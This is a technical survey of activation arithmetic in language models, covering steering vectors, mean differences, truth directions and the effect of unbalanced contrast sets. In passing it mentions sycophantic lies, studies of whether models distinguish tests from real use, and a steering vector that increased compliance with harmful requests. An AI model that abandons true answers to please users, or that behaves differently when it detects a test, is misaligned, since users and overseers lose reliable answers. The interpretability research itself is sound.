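# Contrasting, averaging and interpolating neural network activations: when the result is meaningful

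## Activations, contrasts and averages

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer and position for a given input. Activations are vectors, so researchers can subtract one from another, average several hundred of them, or take a point partway between two. Much of what interpretability researchers report about concepts inside language models, such as the claim that a model has a direction for truth or for refusal, comes from this arithmetic. The arithmetic always gives a result, but whether the result corresponds to anything in the network depends on how the network represents the concept, which varies from concept to concept.

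### Layers, patching and steering

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The attention heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token that might come next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the vector at each position.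 A twenty-token prompt gives 640 residual-stream vectors to choose from, one per layer for each token.

Recording activations shows what a network computes but not what it uses. To find out what it uses, researchers intervene, for example by patching, which means replacing an activation with another one and letting the rest of the network run. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. They ran it on 60 and 10, saved the activations, and patched them into a run on 3 and 10. Where the patch took effect, the model answered 3 instead of 10. If the patched activations had carried the value of the larger number, the model would have answered 60. They evidently carried the larger number's position in the prompt, which was first, and the model then answered with the number in that position.

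Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest method adds a fixed steering vector to the residual stream. A patched activation is one that the model produced on some input, but the sum of an activation and a steering vector may be unlike anything the model produces on ordinary inputs. It is then called an off-distribution activation. The later layers were not trained on such activations, which Braun lists as one possible reason why strong steering makes a model's text incoherent.

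### From word vectors to steering vectors

Researchers were doing arithmetic on word vectors before the transformer was invented. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied networks that learn one vector per word, and found that each relation between words corresponds to a roughly constant offset between their vectors. In their famous example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is very close to the vector for "queen". In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used this principle to build a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", one computes biggest − big + small and takes the nearest word by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two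 vectors point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Their skip-gram method answered 55% of the semantic and 59% of the grammatical questions correctly, counting only exact matches.

The search for the nearest word excluded the words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed those words as answers. The nearest word was then the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases and the added word ("woman") in another 5%. The offset is often too small to leave the neighbourhood of the starting word. When the starting word is excluded, its closest neighbour becomes the answer whatever the offset, and for a singular noun that neighbour is quite often the plural.

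Linzen measured how much of the success came about this way. Ignoring the offset and returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word solved 70% of the plural questions, and moving in the opposite direction to the offset still solved 45%. But over all categories, the offset method scored 60%, against about 24% for the nearest-neighbour shortcut, so the offsets did carry information, though the early accuracy figures overstated how consistent the offsets were. Results also depend heavily on which relations a test contains. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reached 75% on one analogy test and less than 30% on a larger one.

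Each word has one fixed word vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the subtraction to activations from a running language model, in a procedure called activation addition. It takes two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", pads them to the same number of tokens, runs the model on both and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two recordings, multiplied by a coefficient that sets its strength. The procedure requires no training and adds this vector at the same layer while the model processes a user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the model continued a prompt that began "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings to the older model GPT-2-XL at the best layer produced wedding words in more than 90% of its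 completions, compared with about 2% without it.

A single pair is a thin basis for a vector. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, in frequency and in the phrases they usually belong to, and the subtraction keeps all of it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, noted that the one-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and replaced the pair with a data set of several hundred. Each item in it is a contrast pair, two inputs made to differ in one concept and to agree in everything else. Here both inputs are the same multiple-choice question, and only the answer letter at the end changes: one letter stands for the behaviour under study, the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference at the position of that letter,

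v = (1/n) · Σ [ a(question i, matching letter) − a(question i, opposite letter) ],

where a( ) is the residual-stream activation at one layer and the sum runs over all n questions. To steer, one multiplies v by a positive or negative number and adds it at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, for instance, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts being changed by humans) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted.

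### What subtraction removes, and what averaging removes

The two steps of this procedure do different work, which is easier to see if one writes an activation as a sum of parts:

activation = shared context + concept + independent variation, or a = s + c + ε.

The shared context s is whatever the two sides of a pair have in common, such as the topic of the question, its format and its length. The concept c is the contribution that the researcher is after. The independent variation ε is everything else that changes from one example to the next without a pattern. For pair number i, with the concept present on one side only, the two activations are s_i + c + ε_i⁺ and s_i + ε_i⁻. Subtracting them gives

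d_i = c + (ε_i⁺ − ε_i⁻).

Subtracting one side of a single pair from the other removes the shared context completely, however large it was. (If the second side shows the opposite of the concept rather than just its absence, c is the distance between the two.) The variation remains and is somewhat larger, because the difference contains independent variation from both sides.

Averaging n such differences shrinks the variation by a factor of √n, provided it is independent from one pair to the next. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n differences has n times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves 1/n of the original. The typical size of the variation is the square root of its variance, so a hundred pairs reduce it to a tenth and four hundred to a twentieth. Suppose the variation in a single difference is five times as long as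 the concept vector and at right angles to it, which is nearly true of a random vector in thousands of dimensions. One pair then gives a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the concept, a hundred pairs give 0.89, and four hundred give 0.97.

Measurements show much the same pattern. Braun took 36 data sets on the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, computed a steering vector from 500 pairs in each, and compared it with vectors from smaller random subsets. For most data sets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. They also show only that the vector has stabilized, which a wrong vector can do too. If the examples of a concept are always longer than the counterexamples, or always about a different topic, the average preserves that nuisance difference as fully as the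 concept, and adding more pairs does not remove it.

Braun points out that the mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the two means, so the same calculation works on any two sets of examples, even unpaired ones. The result, called the mean difference vector, is the average activation of examples with a concept minus the average activation of examples without it. Pairs give researchers control over s, because it is identical on both sides of a pair. In two unrelated collections of texts, the contexts match only on average, and the mismatch adds to the variation or, worse, becomes a nuisance difference.

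Without the subtraction, what activations have in common can hide the feature of interest. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) wrote activations as a similar sum, with a constant offset common to all text replacing the shared context. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary words most closely aligned with each average. The top five were "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful" for all three genres, because the common offset outweighed the effect of genre. Once they subtracted the mean activation of ordinary training text, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction "humankind" and "interstellar", and sports "victorious" and "cheering". The correction also improved steering. In GPT-J-6B, corrected vectors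 meant to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, reached 45.7% accuracy over six tasks at one layer, compared with 29.2% for the plain averages, though the gain did not appear at every layer.

### Directions and curves

All of this assumes that c is the same vector in every example. The general form of that assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving along one direction changes the degree of one concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. The strong version has counterexamples, but the weak one is hard to refute because a failure for one concept in one model leaves every other case open. Much also depends on how one defines the concept. In a network that had learned the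 board game Othello, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, used to read off a property) distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use a change of coordinates to show that reading a concept and changing it are also separate matters. If one stretches an axis of the activation space to twice its length, a steering vector along that axis doubles, while a probe's weight on it must be halved to give the same reading. A good probe is therefore not automatically a good steering vector, even though both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length.

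On a rival view, many concepts lie on curves or surfaces, called representation manifolds, and an activation's position on the manifold changes with the concept's value. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of points, each from one concept's manifold. The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. In Llama 3.1 8B they found smoothly curved shapes for age, temperature and colour, among others. They call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) studied temporal reasoning in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* and found circles, lines and clusters for different features. *Spokes,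 not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the best-known case, the circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). On a curve, the direction from one value to a neighbouring one depends on the position along the curve, and the average of several points generally falls off the curve.

Even when a plot shows a curve, a straight direction may still control the model's behavior. Numbers form a bent shape inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yet Hindupur and colleagues found a single straight direction in layer 13 that controls which of two numbers the model picks as the larger. In the line-breaking task of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), by contrast, many attention heads together build the curve that a model uses to count characters. The same model may well use the straight part of a concept's representation for one task and the bend for another, so the hypothesis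 needs to be tested with an intervention for each operation.

### Three uses of an average

Researchers average activations for three purposes, and an average that is good for one may be useless for another.

Extracting a direction requires only the difference between two averages. The averages themselves never go back into the model, so they need not be activations the model could have produced. But the concept must be the only systematic difference between the two sets, and it must push activations in roughly the same direction in each example. The other requirements depend on how the vector is used. Yao and colleagues cite work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who used one mean difference vector in two ways. They added it to activations, where its norm (its length) sets the strength of the effect, and they removed from activations their component along it, where only its direction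 matters.

Averages can also be endpoints or intermediate points on a path used to steer a model. Bhalla and colleagues steered a model by moving between centroids. The centroid of a concept value is the average activation of all examples that share it, such as all those with "Wednesday". The simplest path is linear interpolation, (1−t)a + tb for t from 0 to 1, whose halfway point is the average of a and b. Here the averages themselves enter the model, along with every point between them. Both endpoints must therefore lie close to activations that really have the value in question. The straight line between them must also avoid regions where the later layers respond to something else or to nothing in particular, and good endpoints don't guarantee this.

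An average has to meet the strictest requirements when it replaces a real activation. To learn what a part of the network contributes, a researcher may replace its output with its average output over many inputs and see which abilities get worse. The result is meaningful only if the later layers process the average as they would an ordinary output without the input-specific information. The √n rule makes this less likely, because averaging removes almost all of the independent variation that a real activation has, which also makes the average shorter than the activations that went into it.

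## True and false statements: a direction from two averages

One of the best-studied mean difference vectors runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) computed this vector in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, compared it with directions found by training classifiers, and used both to change whether the models classified statements as true or false. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that some of these probes failed on statements containing the word "not". The probes might have picked up something that was only correlated with truth in the training examples.

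### The statements

Marks and Tegmark therefore built data sets, each with one template and one topic, in which little besides truth varies. One set has statements about which country a large city is in ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), another has translations of Spanish words, and a third has comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Each city has one true and one false statement, and each country appears at the same rate in the false statements as in the true ones, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. They built further sets by negating the statements with "not" or joining two of them with "and" or "or".

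The negations also help separate truth from probability. The probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates strongly with the statement's truth for cities (r = 0.85) and for Spanish words (0.95). The correlations for the negated versions are −0.63 and −0.89, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. As a further check, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely.

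"The Geometry of Truth" uses patching to choose which activations to average. The experiment gave LLaMA-2-13B a few labelled examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced its residual-stream vectors, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The replacements that moved the verdict towards "TRUE" were at the city's name, at the last word of the statement and the period after it, and where the model forms its answer. A period has no content of its own, so the vector there presumably summarizes the whole statement. For LLaMA-2-13B, the paper takes the averages at the period, in layer 15. The inner product of an activation with the mean difference vector, δ, is the activation's truth score.

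The competing method, logistic regression, adjusts a linear probe's weights to maximize the probability it assigns to the correct labels. In the 13B and 70B models, the two methods transferred about equally well to new topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. In the smallest model, 7B, the mean difference did worse than logistic regression. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well where truth and probability are positively correlated, but worse than chance on some sets where the correlation is negative.

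### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses these directions by adding each one to the activations at the end of false Spanish translations and subtracting it for true ones. They then checked whether the model labelled the statements "TRUE" or "FALSE", and measured the effect as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. A value of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

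| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
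| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

(In each cell, the first figure is for turning false into true and the second for turning true into false.)

Excluding the last row, the mean difference had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was large in the 13B model, where the mean difference direction computed from statements about cities closed 77% of the gap for false translations, while the logistic regression direction from the same statements closed 13%. In the 70B model, the two methods often had similar effects.

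Two results fit less well. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. In the last row, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text had nearly as much effect in the 13B model as the truth directions, even though it is a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because true translations are almost always the probable ones. If so, probability might also explain part of the effect in the other rows. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where truth and probability are negatively correlated, would be a better test.

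### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

Two directions can sort statements equally well and yet have different effects. A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose truth shifts activations by (1, 0), and another feature, such as how well known the subject is, moves them back and forth along (0.6, 0.8), strongly and independently of truth. This feature is equally common among true and false statements, so it has the same average in both groups and cancels in the subtraction. The mean difference is therefore (1, 0), which is the shift due to truth.

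A classifier instead has to label individual statements, and variation in the other feature makes that harder. A score along (1, 0) picks up 0.6 of every movement along (0.6, 0.8). A score along (0.8, −0.6) picks up none of it, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and still picks up 0.8 of the shift due to truth. If the nuisance variation is strong, removing it helps more than losing a fifth of the signal hurts, so the classifier tends towards (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of only 0.8 with the direction in which truth moves activations.

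The two directions are related through the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much activations vary along each direction and which directions vary together. To estimate it, one subtracts from each activation the mean of its own class, so that the difference between true and false does not count as variation. The classifier's direction is then

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

and multiplying w by Σ gives back δ. In the example, suppose that the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and that the nuisance feature adds a variance of 9 along its own. Then Σ has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and w is (0.676, −0.432), at a cosine of 0.84 to the mean difference. As the nuisance variance grows, the cosine falls to 0.8. The average true and the average false statement lie 0.49 standard deviations apart when scored along δ, and 0.82 when scored along w.

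This correction is the linear discriminant analysis that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. But the "larger than" set has only 1,980 statements, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a vector in the 7B model, so a covariance matrix estimated from it has no ordinary inverse. The correction is also specific to the data used to estimate it, because statements on a different topic have different nuisance variation. Marks and Tegmark applied it only when they tested a probe on statements from its own training set, and used plain δ everywhere else.

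The example also helps interpret the intervention results. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's shift so that it would raise the average false statement's score on that probe to the average true statement's. For the mean difference, this shift is δ itself, or (1, 0) in the example. For the classifier it is (0.64, −0.48), which is shorter and covers only 64% of the distance along the truth direction. Both shifts score 0.8 on the classifier, so they would work equally well if the model's answers depended on the same weighted sum as the classifier's. In LLaMA-2-13B they clearly did not, so the model's answers don't depend on that sum, however well it sorts statements. Some of the classifier's disadvantage may be due to its shorter shift, though, and a longer one in the same direction might have done more.

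### The worst-case argument

In a post on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gives a theoretical reason to prefer δ for editing. Suppose the model contains a linear predictor of the concept, η(x) = β·x + α, with unknown weights β. An edit adds a vector u of length 1 to the activation, which changes the predictor's output by u·β. If β were known, the best u would point along it. Since it is unknown, Belrose looks for the u that does best under the least favourable β.

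The argument requires only a weak restriction on β. The model's predictor must have a lower loss on the researcher's labels than the best constant guess, where the loss is convex and never increases when a prediction moves towards the correct label. The usual losses for training classifiers meet both conditions. The labels can be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the model's own.

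It follows that β·δ is positive. If it were zero or negative, the predictor's average output would be no higher on positive examples than on negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each output with its class average cannot raise the loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because each one moves towards its correct label or stays where it was. The resulting constant guess does at least as well as the predictor, which contradicts the assumption.

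So β has a positive component along δ, but the rest of β is unknown. Only an edit exactly along δ changes the output in the intended direction for every permitted β. If the edit also has a part at right angles to δ, that part could outweigh the effect of the part along δ. In the example above, β could be (1, 5). An edit along (0.8, −0.6) would then change the output by 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, which is the wrong direction, while an edit along (1, 0) would change it by +1.

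The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its minimum size. It also assumes that the model's predictor is linear and stays linear after the edit, which is least certain for large shifts. The proof applies equally to any other linear predictor that beats a constant guess on the same labels, including one that tracks a nuisance difference such as length. The theorem therefore does not protect against unbalanced contrast sets.

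Belrose and colleagues had shown earlier that neutralizing the direction δ is necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear probe could learn about a two-valued concept. Neutralizing δ makes the two class means equal, and then no linear predictor beats a constant guess.

### Negated statements

The assumption that truth shifts every activation by the same vector fails for negations, at least in part of the network. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements. In early layers, the direction from false to true in the statements was opposite to the direction in the negations. A few layers later the two directions were at right angles, and later still they pointed the same way. One interpretation is that the early layers represent how closely two things are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated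 in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France."

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe such cases with two directions instead of one. A general direction t_G separates true from false in all statements, while a polarity-dependent direction t_P separates them one way in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones. Let τ be +1 for true and −1 for false, and p be +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. An activation is then roughly

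a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and polarity. The mean difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_P is the longer of the two and at right angles to t_G, these vectors point more away from each other than together, and a direction learned from affirmative statements gets negated ones wrong. The average of the two mean differences is 2t_G, since the polarity part cancels. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B. A classifier built on it recognized lies that a model had produced in 52 realistic scenarios with an accuracy of 93.8%.

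Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the failure in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated ones. The affirmative and negated mean differences had a cosine of −0.415.

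In the same experiment, Vicidomini also extracted the dominant direction from pairs of both polarities, the one along which the differences between true and false are largest, regardless of sign. It had a cosine of 0.959 to the polarity direction and only 0.157 to t_G, so polarity was the largest component of the differences. Averaging the differences with their signs kept removes this component, but only if the data contain as many negated statements as affirmative ones.

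How far this holds may depend on the layer and the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities got almost all the negated ones wrong in layers 4 to 10, but classified them correctly in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the computation. If they are right, a researcher can avoid much of the problem by choosing a later layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and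 colleagues (2025) tested the same transfer from affirmative to negated statements on six topics in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found more consistent directions in the more capable models.

### How general is a truth direction?

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why such a direction forms. The paper describes a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text in which true statements tended to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Telling the two apart therefore helped the network predict what came next. The network first memorized individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line.

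*Social Priors* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues' general direction separates simple true and false statements well in Qwen3-32B, a recent larger model, with an AUC of 1.0 both within affirmative statements and within negated ones. In 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, the unchanged direction had a median AUC of 0.96 on 200 new statements. It would be less useful in practice than that figure suggests, because with a threshold that mislabels 1% of the false statements as true, it typically identified only half of the true ones.

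The direction works less well when the model has to work out whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country. Its AUC was only 0.57 when the list grew to five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. When they asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the original one.

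In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked on the others, but was close to chance (an AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, so a common direction existed, but no single kind of example was enough to find it. The researchers also tried mean differences but chose logistic regression for its performance across domains, so the mean difference has no general advantage in classification.

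They could predict almost perfectly which probes would transfer, but the ordinary cosine was not the right tool. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer, compared with 98% for a version that takes the covariance of the test data into account:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

Here Σ is the covariance of all the test data, true and false statements together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. In the two-dimensional example, with equally many true and false statements, the mean difference and the direction (0.8, −0.6) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8, but their scores correlate at only 0.44. Two truth directions can therefore have a high cosine and still disagree about many statements. They can also have a low cosine and give similar scores, if they differ mainly along directions in which the activations vary little.

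Ying and colleagues found that steering with directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering with the direction common to all domains slightly worsened its performance. These results are in some tension with those of Marks and Tegmark, who measured whether a model labels a given statement true, which is a different task from answering correctly. The model may use a general truth direction to label statements but not to answer questions.

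### Detecting and steering other concepts

Truth is only one concept, and a rather unusual one. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compared methods on many concepts in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Mean differences were among the best methods for concept detection, or deciding from the activations whether a text contains a given concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second.

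Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many features with only a few active at a time, were not competitive on either task. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the steering result but not the detection result. They used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, which brought sparse autoencoders close to the benchmark's steering result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. A mean difference can be excellent for detecting a concept but weak for producing it, and how weak varies a good deal between behaviours.

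## Contrast sets with a second, unwanted difference

As *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out, the two sides of a contrast set often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format or task framing. The mean difference vector may then encode those features along with the concept or instead of it. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite a "happiness" vector that made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The contrast set may have caused this side effect, or happiness and compliance may be linked in the model itself. An unbalanced contrast set can produce side effects even without such a link.

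### What an unbalanced topic does to the average

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for politeness, and 80% of the polite examples but only 20% of the rude ones are about football. Let c be the shift in activations that politeness causes and t the shift that football causes, with t three times as long as c and at right angles to it. Beyond what the two sides share, the average polite activation contains c + 0.8t and the average rude one 0.2t. The mean difference is therefore

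δ = c + (0.8 − 0.2)·t = c + 0.6t.

If c has length 1, δ extends 1 along politeness and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 along football. Its length is √(1² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.06, which gives a cosine of about 0.49 with politeness and 0.87 with football. Steering with δ pushes activations almost twice as far towards football as towards politeness. The distortion depends only on the gap between the two shares:

| Football among polite / rude examples | Cosine with politeness | Cosine with football |
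|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 55% / 45% | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

A larger sample reduces only imbalances that arise by chance. If half of all texts on each side are about football, random samples of 50 per side will typically differ by about 10 percentage points in their share of football texts, and samples of 5,000 by about one point. Agreement among pairs does not rule out a systematic imbalance, because pairs that all have the same unwanted difference also agree closely.

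### Balancing the two sides

The direct remedy is to make the nuisance feature equally common on both sides. Without pairs, a researcher can sort the examples into four groups (polite and rude, with and without football), average each group, subtract rude from polite within each topic, and average the two differences. In the example, the football texts give (c + t) − t = c and the others give c − 0 = c, so the topic cancels regardless of group size. This requires topic labels and enough examples in all four groups. It also assumes that the concept shifts activations by the same vector in both topics. Otherwise, as with affirmative and negated statements, the result is only the average of the two shifts.

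*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses a crossed design of this kind to study whether a model internally distinguishes tests from real use. The usual contrast compares benchmark questions with casual requests, which also differ in format, and the paper notes that probes reach nearly 100% accuracy on this contrast through format alone. In the balanced version, the test and real-use sides each contain both benchmark-style and casual-style texts. The researchers also matched the length distributions of the benchmark questions and the casual requests, and removed leftovers such as "Answer:" fields from the rewritten texts.

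Balancing deals only with the differences that someone has thought of. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that uses no labels, shows how the remaining differences can dominate the result. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method presents each question twice, once with each of its two possible answers, and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions sum to one. Before training the probe, it subtracts each side's mean activation from that side's activations, which removes the difference caused by the templates' wording. If the correct answers are evenly divided between the two sides, truth cancels out of the difference between the means, so the subtraction removes the unwanted difference and leaves truth in place.

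But the most prominent feature in what remains may be something other than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to address this problem. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant, some probe outputs that property and achieves the best possible score on the method's training objective. The objective alone therefore gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth.

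### The planted-topic experiment

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how an unbalanced data set affects the vectors. They took ten concepts from AxBench and grouped the instructions into five topics by clustering their activations. They then built two data sets of equal size, one with the natural proportions of the topics and the other with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

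They used the data to test Contrastive Covariance Steering, a method that needs labels for the concepts but not for the topics. (It has the same initials as Contrast-Consistent Search but is otherwise unrelated.) It relies on the other concepts in the data set to reveal which directions are specific to the target concept:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average these class means to get the grand mean. The target's displacement, δ, is its class mean minus the grand mean.
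2. Compute a scatter matrix S for each concept, by subtracting the grand mean from every activation and averaging the products of each remainder with itself (xxᵀ). For a direction w of length 1, wᵀSw is then the mean squared distance from the grand mean along w. It includes both the variation within the class and the displacement of the whole class.
3. Compute A = S_target − r · S_others, where S_others is the average scatter matrix of the other concepts and r is a weight.
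4. Take the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are the perpendicular directions along which the target scatters most after the penalty for scatter in the other classes.
5. Project δ onto the subspace that these directions span. Scale the result to length 1 and add it at each token, with a strength proportional to the length of that token's activation.

The weight r has a large effect in the football example. Suppose k = 1 and the data contain many other concepts, each with 20% of its examples about football. With r = 1, the variation in football within the classes cancels, so A equals δδᵀ and the projection leaves δ unchanged, with a cosine of 0.49 with politeness. The cosine rises to 0.77 with r = 3 and to 0.99 with r = 10. Football varies in the other classes and politeness does not, so a larger r penalizes only football. In their main experiments, Xenos and colleagues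 chose k and r for each concept by cross-validation, and the chosen values of r ranged from 0 to 300.

The baseline in the planted-topic experiment was δ without the projection. On the skewed data, δ had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, while the new method's vector had a cosine of 0.071. A language model also rated each generated response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The baseline's score fell from 0.565 on the data with natural proportions to 0.306 on the skewed data. The new method scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of its score on the data with natural proportions.

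For comparison, Xenos and colleagues used the topic labels to compute the planted direction u, then removed it from the baseline vector δ with δ − u(uᵀδ). This scored 0.583, slightly higher than the baseline without any skew, so the natural proportions may also have been a little unbalanced.

The experiment covers ten concepts and one kind of nuisance. In the broader comparison, across three models and four domains, the method beat all six other activation-based methods in each of the 12 settings. A plain instruction in the prompt still did better on AxBench, scoring 0.97 compared with the method's 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the target's examples share a feature that never varies in the other classes, such as an unusual format, the third step doesn't penalize that feature, so it stays in the vector.

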